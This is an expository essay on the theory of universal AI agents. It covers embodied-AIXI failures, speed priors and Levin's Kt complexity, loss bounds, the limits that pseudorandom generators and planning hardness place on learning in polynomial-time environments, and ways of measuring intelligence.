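In the forum post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AIXItl's optimality claim fails once the agent is a physical machine that others can inspect. In one of his examples, two robots, Rob and Omega, play a trading game. Rob's cargo is worth \$1 and Omega's is worth \$100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that commits Rob to dropping its cargo. A short program written for the game can meet this condition, but AIXItl can't, even if the game is repeated, because it controls only what goes into Rob's output register.

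Soares's second game doesn't require anyone to read code. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a long calculation that heats Rob up. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects whenever it rises, which leaves both players with 1. A program that simply cooperates stays cool and earns 200 in 100 rounds. AIXItl runs its huge list of programs in every cycle, so it is always hot and earns 100.

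One commenter blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, arguing that no program could do well if, say, its robot could not move right. The commenter added that people could not win these games either, because they cannot rewrite their brains at will or stop their brains from giving off heat. Soares answered that an ideal agent should win even if people can't. Connecting AIXItl's output to its own code would not be a simple solution because, as another commenter noted, AIXItl would probably destroy itself before learning how the machine works.

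A third commenter proposed a safer arrangement in which the robot saves a backup of AIXItl, runs a program that AIXItl has written, and then restores the backup. The program must be in a language in which every program halts, and it cannot alter the backup. AIXItl could then rewrite most of the robot's memory, perhaps including the registers that Omega inspects. This answers the narrow claim that a machine running AIXItl can never change its code. But AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and it would have no control over the backup.

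Someone suggested that Rob could run hot in every round of the temperature game and mostly cooperate. Omega would then learn nothing from Rob's temperature and might do better to cooperate too. That could work against an opponent that adapts, but in Soares's game Omega has committed itself to defecting.

Another commenter correctly objected that AIXItl is superior only to programs that provably perform well, so Soares had overstated the optimality claim. But AIXItl still does worse in the temperature game than a program that meets all the conditions of Hutter's theorem. The program that always cooperates can meet them by giving itself a rating of 0 in every cycle, since it is easy to prove that this never overrates it. AIXItl's rating is at least as high, as the theorem implies, but AIXItl earns half as much.

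The theorem assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Under that assumption, AIXItl can correctly predict that Omega will defect in every round, but it cannot represent that Omega would cooperate with a cooler machine. A smaller class of environments would not change this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* later set out to prove that AIXI has failures of this general kind, caused by treating the agent as separate from its world.

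## Speed priors: weighting environments by running time

A speed prior keeps every environment in AIXI's class but gives less weight to those that take long to compute. AIXItl sets a fixed limit on running time, whereas an agent with a speed prior can still assign high probability to a slow environment if the evidence is strong enough. Using a speed prior would make AIXI computable without anyone having to choose a time limit in advance.

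### Levin's Kt complexity

Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's theory into rigorous form, also combined length and running time in a single measure:

$$Kt(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that the program $p$ takes to print $x$. Adding one bit to $p$ counts as much as doubling its running time.

Suppose two programs print the same string. The first is 10 bits long and runs for $2^{40}$ steps, so its Kt score is 10 + 40 = 50. The second is 30 bits long and runs for $2^{10}$ steps, so its Kt score is 30 + 10 = 40. Weighting by length alone favors the first program by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, while weighting by Kt favors the second by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

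The score is also the logarithm of the time Levin's search takes to finish the program. The search runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, so a program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps finishes after about $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps of the whole search. At a billion steps per second, the second program would produce the string after about 18 minutes, and the first after 13 days. Kt is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because a search can try every program short and fast enough to have a lower score.

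### Schmidhuber's argument from limited resources

Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) built a prior on this trade-off between length and time. He argued, and restated in *The New AI* (2003), that some machine probably computes the data we observe and that this machine, like any other, has limited resources. He therefore postulates that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within $t$ steps should be at most inversely proportional to $t$.

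He defines the speed prior of a string as the probability that a random procedure's output begins with that string. In this procedure, a computer runs a program and tosses a coin for each program bit when it needs one. It starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever the allowance runs out, another toss decides whether the computer doubles it or stops, and each new program bit halves the allowance. Each bit therefore lowers the program's weight twice, because the coin has to land the right way and because the allowance shrinks. A program with $\ell$ bits and $t$ steps has a weight of about $2^{-2\ell}/t$.

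Solomonoff's theory requires only that a program can calculate the probabilities of the data, so it allows for true randomness in the world. Schmidhuber makes the stronger assumption that a deterministic computation produces the data, including whatever looks random.

### Loss bounds for two speed priors

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to prove how well such priors predict in general. They call Schmidhuber's prior $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and add a second one that follows Kt more directly:

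$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)} \qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x) := \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Both sums run over all programs that print $x$, and the first formula is correct up to a constant factor. The two priors rank the two programs above differently. $S_{Kt}$ gives them weights of $2^{-50}$ and $2^{-40}$, so it favours the longer, faster program. $S_{\text{Fast}}$, Schmidhuber's own prior, gives them about $2^{-60}$ and $2^{-70}$, so it favours the shorter, slower one. But both priors satisfy his postulate, and under both, programs much slower than the fastest one that fits the data contribute less and less as the data grow.

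The main theorem applies to $S_{Kt}$ and to any source $\mu$ that is "estimable in polynomial time", which means that a program can calculate its probabilities, up to a constant factor, in a polynomial number of steps. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over the first $n$ predictions,

$$L_S(n) - L_\mu(n) \;\le\; 2D_n + 2\sqrt{D_n \, L_\mu(n)}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

Here $L_S(n)$ is the expected total loss of a predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$, and $L_\mu(n)$ is that of a predictor that knows $\mu$. The difference is at most $O(\sqrt{n \log n})$, so the extra loss per prediction tends to zero. If the source is deterministic and correct predictions have zero loss, then $L_\mu(n) = 0$ and the bound shrinks to $2D_n$, which is $O(\log n)$.

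Filan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. For random sources, the double penalty on length means their method gives only a bound that grows in proportion to $n$, which any predictor meets. A program that prints 1,000 coin flips must contain them, and under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ those bits multiply its weight by $2^{-2000}$ instead of $2^{-1000}$. Filan and colleagues suspect that no useful bound holds for random sources.

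In the deterministic case, either prior's total loss is at most $-2\ln S(x)$. For $S_{Kt}$, this is at most $2 \ln 2$ (about 1.39) times the sum of the program's length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Suppose the true rule has a 100-bit program that needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. The predictor then makes at most 194 errors over a million bits. Without the time penalty, the same formula gives a bound of 139.

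### When the true environment is slow

In the earlier example of the coin that always lands heads, the environment's weight was fixed, so lowering it reduced the agent's reward by a fixed amount. Under a speed prior, an environment's weight is $2^{-\ell}/t$, and $t$ grows with the history, so the prior no longer gives each history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it. Dominance holds only with a factor that shrinks over time, and the guarantee depends on how fast it shrinks.

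With $n^2$ steps, the factor shrinks slowly enough to add only 55 errors to the bound over a million bits. If the same 100-bit rule needed $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, the bound would be about 1,500 errors in a million bits, still a small fraction. With $2^n$ steps, the bound exceeds $n$, the total number of predictions, so it guarantees nothing.

The problem comes from programs that merely store the bits seen so far and copy them out. If the copying instruction takes 20 bits, such a copier scores about $n + 20 + \log_2 n$ on Kt after $n$ bits of data. If the true rule is 100 bits long and needs $n^2$ steps, it scores $100 + 2\log_2 n$, which is lower than the copier's score from 87 bits onward. If it needs $2^n$ steps, it scores $100 + n$, and the copier's score stays lower until $n$ reaches $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$ bits. Copiers exist for every possible next bit, so they give no reason to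 expect a 0 rather than a 1. While the copiers score lower, the predictor treats the sequence as noise unless some faster rule fits the data.

Putnam's argument proves that the predictor fails on some sequences, which the loss of a guarantee alone does not. A program can approximate $S_{\text{Fast}}$ in exponential time, so a predictor that uses the approximation gets every prediction wrong on some sequence that is also computable in exponential time.

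Genewein and colleagues describe the speed prior as a restriction of AIXI's class of environments. Every environment keeps a positive weight under the definition, but if an environment's running time grows exponentially, its weight can fall as fast as the evidence for it builds up. The description is therefore more accurate than the definition suggests.

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study whether further computation is likely to reveal a shorter description of some data, given the improvements found so far, under three priors, including a speed prior. They prove that the chance of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one. A learner that stops searching for this reason saves computation if its environment is fast to compute, but in a slow environment it could give up on the true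 rule before that rule's program had produced any output.

### Does the real world run on fast programs?

On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber supports his prior with an everyday comparison. Most data generated on a personal computer take a few microseconds to compute, some take seconds, a few take hours, and very few take days. This is true, but those files exist because somebody was willing to wait for them, so their computing times are better evidence of how long people will wait than of how physics works.

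He also draws predictions about physics, on the assumption, due to the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, that a deterministic computation produces the universe:

- The universe will not get many times older than it is now. The chance that it lasts $2^n$ times longer than it has so far is at most about $2^{-n}$.
- Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, come from a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists could discover.
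- Large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would require exponentially growing computational resources.

A large quantum computer that worked well would therefore count against him. The prediction about randomness is harder to test, because finding the generator would confirm it but no failed search could refute it. In 2003 Schmidhuber acknowledged that there was no evidence for such a generator and suggested this was mainly because few people had looked.

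The loss bounds require much less of the world than this. Suppose that simulating the world takes $10^{60}$ steps for every bit the agent observes. The base-2 logarithm of $10^{60}$ is about 200, so this adds at most about 280 errors over the agent's whole life, compared with a world that takes one step per bit. If a quantum computer of fixed size takes $2^{300}$ steps per bit to simulate, $S_{Kt}$ starts out heavily biased against worlds where such a computer works, but a few hundred bits of evidence can overcome the bias. Someone who uses a speed prior can therefore assume only that the time needed to simulate the world does not grow exponentially with the length of the history, which is far more plausible than Schmidhuber's assumption.

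### Computable but too expensive to run

Filan and colleagues also prove how long it takes to approximate the two priors to within any fixed percentage. In the table, $n$ is the length of the string.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time that suffices for any string | Exponential in $n$ | Doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Does polynomial time suffice for every string? | No | No |
| Time that suffices along a sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

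Both answers in the middle row follow from Putnam's argument. If a program could approximate the prior in polynomial time, the argument would give a polynomial-time sequence that the program fails to predict. But the prior learns every deterministic polynomial-time sequence, so no such program exists.

An algorithm can calculate $S_{\text{Fast}}$ in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, where $\ell$ is the program's length, and adds up the weights of those that print the string. After $k$ phases it has taken $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps, and the weight it has missed is at most $2^{-k}$. A patternless 50-bit string has a prior probability of roughly $2^{-100}$, so estimating that probability to within a factor of two takes about 102 phases and $10^{33}$ steps. At $10^{18}$ steps per second, that is about 30 million years. For $S_{Kt}$, the missed weight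 may shrink only in proportion to $1/k$, because so many long programs could print the string quickly. The same algorithm would then need about $2^{52}$ phases, and a number of steps with more than a quadrillion digits.

The polynomial time in the last row includes a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about $10^{60}$. The running time grows slowly with the amount of data, but it is too long for any computer even when there is little data.

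An agent needs still more computation because planning requires it to calculate the prior probability of each continuation it considers. A program can approximate all these probabilities and so find an action within a small margin of the best one, which makes the agent computable in the sense that AIXI is not. But the penalty on running time only reduces the weight of slow programs. The agent still has to run enormous numbers of programs to find out which ones fit its history.

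Filan and colleagues' theorems cover only prediction, not an AIXI built on a speed prior. Schmidhuber proposed such an agent, AIS, in 2003. He states that its predictions of its own percepts converge to the truth if the speed prior dominates the true environment. AIXI has a similar guarantee, but neither guarantee ensures good actions. A world that gives no reward after the agent first presses the wrong button is quick to compute, so a time penalty does not prevent dogmatic priors.

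A speed prior could also make an agent short-sighted. If a program prints one bit per step, doubling the length of the history doubles the running time and halves the program's weight. An agent that treats the missing probability as the chance that the world will end, as AIXI does, then assigns only a 50% chance to the world reaching twice its present age. This doesn't affect a predictor that only picks the more likely next bit, but an agent that adds up rewards as they arrive will undervalue distant ones unless its designer rescales the probabilities.

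*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses a prior that limits memory instead of time, but describes the resulting agent as "not remotely tractable".

### Smaller sets of programs, and sampling

A hard limit on running time can greatly reduce the computation a predictor needs. Filan and colleagues compare their prior with a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk, which fixes a polynomial limit on running time and a limit on program length in advance. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time and learns every source within those limits, but it may fail on a source that takes slightly longer. $S_{Kt}$ doesn't require choosing these limits, but it takes much more computation because it covers every polynomial running time at once.

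Other researchers have restricted the set of programs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a finite speed prior over programs of a fixed length, because running every program for every length of time is impractical. The paper notes that this version need not converge to the full prior. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) lists all programs up to a certain length in a tiny language and calculates their weights exactly, with a time penalty in some of its tests. The results are a sensible standard for judging language models, but there is no reason to expect such a small set of programs to include one that describes the real world.

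*Learning with Simulators* (2026) draws approximate samples from a time-bounded universal distribution instead of calculating its probabilities, because calculating them efficiently is possible, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions do not exist. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey the related question of when estimates of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would make Solomonoff's prediction method efficient.

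## Polynomial-time environments

A designer could remove slow environments instead of giving them less weight, keeping only polynomial-time environments, whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the history. Unlike the class of all computable environments, this class can be listed by a program, which sets a time limit for each candidate and supplies a default answer when the time runs out. The method for building a computable near-optimal agent therefore applies.

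That agent may still be too slow to use. If modern cryptography is secure, no polynomial-time agent can handle every fast environment, although some narrower learning tasks are feasible. Putnam's argument alone is not enough to prove this, because it rules out only a predictor that is as fast as the environments and learns them all. A predictor that takes the square of their running time would still be polynomial, and his argument does not rule it out.

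### Whether nature computes quickly

The main reason to choose this class is the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical process with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Learning with Simulators* calls the underlying belief that simple and efficient mechanisms govern nature a tacit assumption of the natural sciences. Scientists write workable simulators for weather, epidemics and the spread of opinions. If the thesis is true, the class of polynomial-time environments contains the real world, and a designer loses nothing by excluding slower environments.

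Quantum computing remains an exception to the thesis that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical process in polynomial time. A quantum computer can factor a number in time polynomial in its number of digits, and no known method does this on an ordinary computer. The obvious way to simulate 300 quantum bits requires tracking $2^{300}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. One remedy is to let the environment's program run on a quantum computer too. This makes the thesis plausible again, but the resulting class of environments is larger and no easier to learn.

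The forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* reaches a similar restriction from biology, arguing that evolution could select only for an intelligence that nature can measure with bounded resources. The post also considers the possibility that intelligence is easy to measure but infeasible to produce. Humans would then exist only because of a stroke of luck, which only those who benefited from it could notice, and engineers could build an AI only by using the human brain as a template. Engineers have since trained AI systems without such a template, which is evidence against this possibility.

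However, a test that takes little compute can produce abilities well beyond those it tests. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans are also reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. The argument from evolution therefore does not show that an agent should treat slow environments as impossible.

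### A fast sequence that no fast learner can predict

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Consider a passive environment that prints the output of a generator with a 256-bit seed and gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent guesses correctly. Its program, including the seed, might be 2,000 bits long, and each new bit takes very little time to compute. A limit on running time therefore does not exclude this environment, and a speed prior hardly penalises it.

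The universal mixture makes at most 2,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is, because its total log loss is at most 2,000 bits and each wrong guess adds at least one bit. A predictor that knows the generator and lacks only the seed can guarantee at most 256 mistakes by following the majority vote of all seeds that fit the data, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds. But there are about $10^{77}$ seeds, so at $10^{18}$ seeds per second, the first vote would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

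An efficient predictor can't do noticeably better than chance on a secure generator's bits. Suppose one guessed 51% of a million bits correctly. On real coin flips it would get about 500,000 right, typically within 500 or so, so a score of 510,000 would show that the bits came from the generator. The predictor would then be an efficient test that distinguishes the generator's bits from coin flips, and no such test exists if the generator is secure.

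Goldberg and colleagues explain that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography assumes they do.

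"Efficient" describes how the work grows as the seed gets longer. For a seed of 256 bits, trying every seed takes a fixed amount of work, though far too much to be feasible. The class of polynomial-time environments contains generators with seeds of every length. If one-way functions exist, no learner can predict all of them in time polynomial in the seed's length.

Lowering the standard for learning does not help much. Goldberg and colleagues rank five kinds of efficient learning, from continuing any sequence that a short, fast program produces down to predicting typical functions on typical inputs slightly better than a coin flip. Each kind makes the next one possible, and even the weakest would break every one-way function. The proof uses a family of fast functions that look random to anyone without the key. A learner that sees some values of a random function and predicts a new one is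 right half the time. If it does better on functions from the family, its success rate distinguishes them from random functions, so the family is not secure.

Goldberg and colleagues add that the success of machine learning doesn't contradict these results, because they rule out guarantees that cover arbitrary circuits, while practical systems deal with much more structured data. An agent that meets encrypted messages can usually treat them as noise and lose little. The generator is a problem for a guarantee that covers every fast environment, but an agent may do well in most of the world without such a guarantee.

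### A lock with a 30-bit password

An environment can also be hard to learn because it provides too little information. The password game in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is trivial to simulate, since the program only compares the agent's entry with a stored string. But a 30-bit password has about 1.07 billion possible values. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take 34 years, and the average search would take 17.

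More computing power does not help an agent open the lock. AIXI could work out the pseudorandom generator's seed from the bits it had seen, but the lock provides no information from which to work out the password. AIXI has to try entries like any other agent, so excluding slow environments does not make the lock easier to open.

If the lock beeped at the first wrong bit, the agent could correct one bit at a time and would open the lock after at most 30 failed attempts. The program for the beeping lock is about as long and as fast as the original. So neither the length nor the running time of an environment's program determines how long an agent needs to learn it.

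### Planning in a known environment

Even an agent that knows its environment exactly may be unable to find a good action. Suppose a lock displays a 256-bit number and opens for any string whose hash is that number. The agent has the lock's complete program and can quickly check any candidate string, but if the hash is a one-way function, no efficient method will find one that works. Once it knew the program, AIXI would open the lock on its first attempt, because it can check all the strings before it acts.

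Partly observed environments are hard to plan in even if they have few states. Planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which reflects the number of situations a plan has to cover. With two possible observations per cycle, a ten-cycle plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories of observations, and with two actions there are about $10^{308}$ such plans. If the agent could see the state directly and there were 100 states, it would have to choose only 1,000 actions, and could choose them one at a time, working backwards from the last cycle.

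Traps make even approximate planning NP-hard when the agent is unsure only between a few simple environments. For example, an agent might have to set 100 switches up or down, one after another, without being able to change any of them later. Each hypothesis specifies a position for each of three switches. If the agent sets at least one of the three to its specified position, a lamp lights and the agent earns 1 in every cycle from then on. If it reaches the last switch without lighting the lamp, it never earns anything.

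Suppose there are 400 equally likely hypotheses. An agent that knew which one was true would need to get only one switch right, but an agent that doesn't know has to find the setting that lights the lamp under as many hypotheses as possible. This is the optimisation version of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic. If each hypothesis involves three different switches, setting the switches at random works for seven eighths of the hypotheses on average, and it is NP-hard to do noticeably better, even when some setting works for all of them.

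If the agent can return to the start of the row, the same game becomes easy, even though each hypothesis is equally quick to simulate in both versions. The agent first sets every switch up and, if that fails, sets every switch down. One of these attempts must succeed, because the true hypothesis either includes an "up" position or consists of three "down" positions. The agent therefore needs at most two passes along the row and avoids an optimisation problem that may have no efficient solution.

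### Learning a fixed rule from any fast process

The best positive result for the whole class is about a narrower task, which is to label each data point rather than predict what comes next. In *Learning with Simulators*, Sasha Voitovych and colleagues consider a learner that sees a data point in each of $T$ rounds, guesses a yes-or-no label, and then learns the correct label. For example, a clinic might measure each new patient's temperature and predict whether a test will be positive. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known set, for instance that the test is positive whenever the temperature is above some unknown cutoff.

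The set's VC dimension measures its difficulty. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can be chosen to give any single temperature either label, but no cutoff makes 37 degrees positive and 39 degrees negative. "Positive between two limits" rules have a VC dimension of 2.

Any set of rules with a finite VC dimension is learnable if the patients are independent draws from one population. But a learner can't learn even a simple temperature cutoff if an adversary chooses the patients. The adversary can always present a temperature halfway between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, and declare the learner's guess wrong. The learner is then wrong every time, even though some cutoff fits all the answers. Real patients fit neither description, since in an epidemic today's patients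 depend on yesterday's.

Voitovych and colleagues assume only that some program can sample the whole sequence of data points within a known polynomial time limit $p$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension and $K$ the length of the shortest program that does this. A single algorithm then achieves, for every such process and every rule in the set,

$$\text{expected regret} \;\lesssim\; d\log T + d\cdot 2^{K + 2\log K}$$

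The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The regret is the number of mistakes, because the true rule makes none. The second term does not depend on $T$, so the share of wrong guesses tends to zero.

The algorithm never needs to find out which process produces the data:

1. Draw sample histories from a universal sampler, which picks a program at random, favouring shorter ones, and runs it within a time limit somewhat longer than $p$.
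2. Collect data points from these histories and list every way in which a rule in the set could label them. The VC dimension keeps this list short. A thousand different temperatures have $2^{1000}$ conceivable labellings, but cutoffs produce only 1,001 of them.
3. Construct one candidate rule for each labelling on the list.
4. In each round, choose a candidate at random and use its guess. Candidates that have made more mistakes get a smaller chance.

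The method works because the sampler dominates every process in the class, much as the universal mixture dominates every environment. It gives each history at least about $2^{-K}/K^2$ times the probability the true process gives it. So with enough samples, the candidate cutoffs are closely spaced where real patients are likely to be.

The term $2^{K+2\log K}$ comes from sampling blindly. It is about 100,000 for a process with a 10-bit program, 400 million for 20 bits and $10^{34}$ for 100 bits. For any realistic process, the guarantee would become meaningful only after far more rounds than anyone could play. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm whose regret is only about $d \log T + dK$, which for cutoffs and a 100-bit process is a little over a hundred mistakes, up to a constant factor. But its running time is exponential in $T$.

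The faster algorithm runs in time polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$ if it can call a subroutine that finds a rule in the set to fit given labelled data. This is reasonable for $d = 1$, but with $d = 10$ and a thousand rounds, $T^d$ is $10^{30}$. The paper proves that no algorithm of this type can avoid exponential growth in $d$. It also proves that the true rule must belong to the set. Otherwise, a learner may do worse than the best cutoff by an amount that grows in proportion to $T$, even when the set contains only cutoffs and the learner has any finite number of samples from the true process.

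The labels must also follow a rule that is fixed before the data appear. Suppose a computer generates temperatures by repeatedly halving an interval. Each temperature is the midpoint of the remaining interval, and a coin flip, recorded as the label, decides whether the next one is higher or lower. The process is quick to sample, and some cutoff fits all the labels. But even a learner that knows exactly how the process works is wrong half the time, because each label depends on a coin flip the learner has not seen.

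Above all, the process is passive. The whole sequence of data points is drawn before the first round, so a guess changes neither the next patient nor the rule, and the learner sees the correct label whatever it guessed. The theorem doesn't cover the password game, because a wrong password reveals only that it was wrong. It also wouldn't cover a doctor who chose treatments, because the treatments would affect who came back. The theorem needs a much weaker assumption than the usual one of independent data, but it does not cover an agent that acts.

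### Why sampling from the start is easier than continuing

This theorem is compatible with the pseudorandom generator, because the learner would still find the cutoff without predicting any block if the data points were blocks of the generator's output. The universal sampler only has to pick a program and run it to produce a complete history, but to continue the history seen so far it would have to find programs that reproduce that history, which for the generator means finding the seed.

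Voitovych and colleagues prove that a learner able to sample continuations could compete with the best rule in the set, even if no rule were exactly right. It would run in time polynomial in $T$ and $d$, and its regret would grow roughly as $\sqrt{dT}$. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can sample continuations from the universal sampler, but it is possible for some smaller classes. In a linear dynamical system, for example, each state is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus random noise. If the matrix is unknown, a simple formula gives the probabilities of all the possible matrices after any history, so a program can draw one of them and run the system forward from the present. The regret guarantee holds even for systems that never settle into a stable pattern, provided that they don't grow exponentially.

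A limit on running time can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study how well the universal mixture predicts the labels $f(x_i)$ in a sequence $x_1 f(x_1) x_2 f(x_2) \ldots$, where the strings $x_i$ need not come from a computable process. If $e$ is the probability given to the wrong bit, the sum of $e^{\gamma}$ over the label positions is finite for every $\gamma > 1$. Their bound on such sums is exponential in the length of the pattern's program for general patterns in a sequence, but only polynomial in the length of the program for $f$ when predicting labels, provided that $f$ runs within some fixed computable time limit. The predictor has unlimited computing power, so the improvement comes entirely from restricting $f$.

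### If compressibility were easy to estimate

Predicting the data themselves would become feasible if a program could efficiently recognise compressible strings. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima published a theorem to this effect in 2026, which Goldberg and colleagues explain. The theorem assumes a fast randomised algorithm that can tell strings with a short, fast program from strings that no short program can produce, however long it runs. Such an algorithm roughly estimates time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given number of steps.

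The source is any randomised program of at most $s$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps and prints $m$ blocks of $n$ bits. After each block, the learner has to generate the next one with nearly the right probabilities. It may be off by $\varepsilon$, and it may fail at a share $\delta$ of the positions. Under the assumption, it can do this in time polynomial in all these quantities once

$$m \;\geq\; \tilde{O}\!\left(n^2 \cdot s \cdot \varepsilon^{-6} \cdot \delta^{-5}\right)$$

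where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For single bits, a 100-bit source, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both equal to 0.1, this is about $10^{13}$ observations. Solomonoff's method, with unlimited computing time, needs about $s\,\varepsilon^{-2}\delta^{-1}$, or 100,000. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

Solomonoff's method considers only continuations from programs that reproduce the entire history, a slow step that the proof has to avoid. Earlier methods for sampling such continuations take time exponential in the history's "computational depth", roughly how many bits shorter its shortest description becomes when programs have unlimited running time. The depth can be about as large as $s$, so a 100-bit source could require on the order of $2^{100}$ steps.

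Hirahara and Nanashima divide the history into long blocks. The candidate programs can consult all the earlier blocks as free input and must reproduce only what has been seen of the current block. Under the theorem's assumption, the depth of the whole history is at most about $s$, and the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier ones given, add up to little more than that. The average depth over many blocks is of order $\log t$, and a time exponential in $\log t$ is polynomial in $t$. Starting afresh with each block loses some accuracy, but the loss per block is small if the blocks are long enough.

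If one-way functions exist, the theorem's assumption is false, because it would let the learner predict the output of pseudorandom generators. No one can therefore expect to use the theorem as a practical method, but it does show that recognising compressible strings is the only obstacle to efficient prediction in this class. Voitovych and colleagues cite a similar earlier result by Hirahara and Nanashima: if one-way functions do not exist, a learner can efficiently predict sequences from any time-bounded process.

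Planning could remain hard even then. Nobody knows whether a fast way to estimate time-bounded complexity would lead to fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, even on typical inputs. Goldberg and colleagues remark that such a result would make compression the basis of efficient planning and decision-making as well as prediction. Without such a result, an agent might be able to predict every fast environment but not work out how to set the 100 switches.

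### Which classes are feasible

Since the full polynomial-time class is probably too hard, one can look for smaller classes with efficient learners. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) does this for deterministic sequences by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with measures that are easier to handle. One is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules in which each rule either names a symbol or joins the strings produced by two earlier rules. If the sequence has $n$ symbols and its smallest program has $m$ rules, Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times $m \log n$ mistakes. It runs in polynomial time, and in nearly linear time on highly compressible sequences.

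The Thue-Morse sequence, for example, starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s exchanged, giving 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on. It never becomes periodic, but about 40 rules produce its first million bits, so the bound is about 800 mistakes, up to a constant. A patternless string of a million bits needs about 50,000 rules, so the bound is about a million mistakes, which guarantees nothing. The output of a secure generator looks equally patternless. The predictor is efficient because its measure counts such output as complex, even though a short, fast program produces it. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) introduces further measures and examines the trade-off between a predictor's efficiency and the range of sequences it can learn.

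*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an earlier work by Kosoy, lists a few feasible priors for agents that act. These include priors over Markov decision processes with few states and no traps, and priors over some larger processes in which a limited set of features determines what happens next.

Kosoy finds three shortcomings in the feasible priors:

- **They exclude traps.** The agent must be able to get back from every state.
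- **They usually have no form of Occam's razor.** In a corridor of 100 squares, a step to the right might always lead to the next square. An agent with a separate table entry for each square has to learn this 100 times, because its prior does not favour one rule that covers them all.
- **They are too poor to describe the real world.** A state is a complete configuration, so a room with 30 lamps, each on or off, already has over a billion states.

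The polynomial-time class, by contrast, allows traps, supports a preference for short programs, and is rich enough to describe almost anything people know how to simulate. But it limits only the time needed to simulate an environment. Kosoy notes that a feasible agent typically needs each environment in its class to have a nearly optimal policy that is feasible to compute. The lock that displays a hash is quick to simulate, but it has no such policy if the hash is one-way. A class small enough to exclude every environment like it may also exclude the true environment.

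## Levels of intelligence in place of one universal score

A theorist can rank many classes of environments by difficulty and ask how far up the ranking an agent gets, instead of searching for one class that is neither too large nor too small. This approach restricts only the test and leaves open which environments the agent should consider possible. The ranking would replace the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments.

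Genewein and colleagues rely on that score to treat intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at its upper end. They place human-level AI at about the ability of a median person, and superintelligence clearly above tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They argue that neither term needs an exact threshold on a continuum. They use the score only as a guide and accept that a real system may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

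Very simple environments determine most of the score, however. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that about 16 environments with programs of up to four bits would have roughly 95% of the weight. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an agent gets less credit for environments with longer programs, even though they are usually harder, and that we don't judge human intelligence this way. He also objected that the score counts rewards from the first cycle, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges them.

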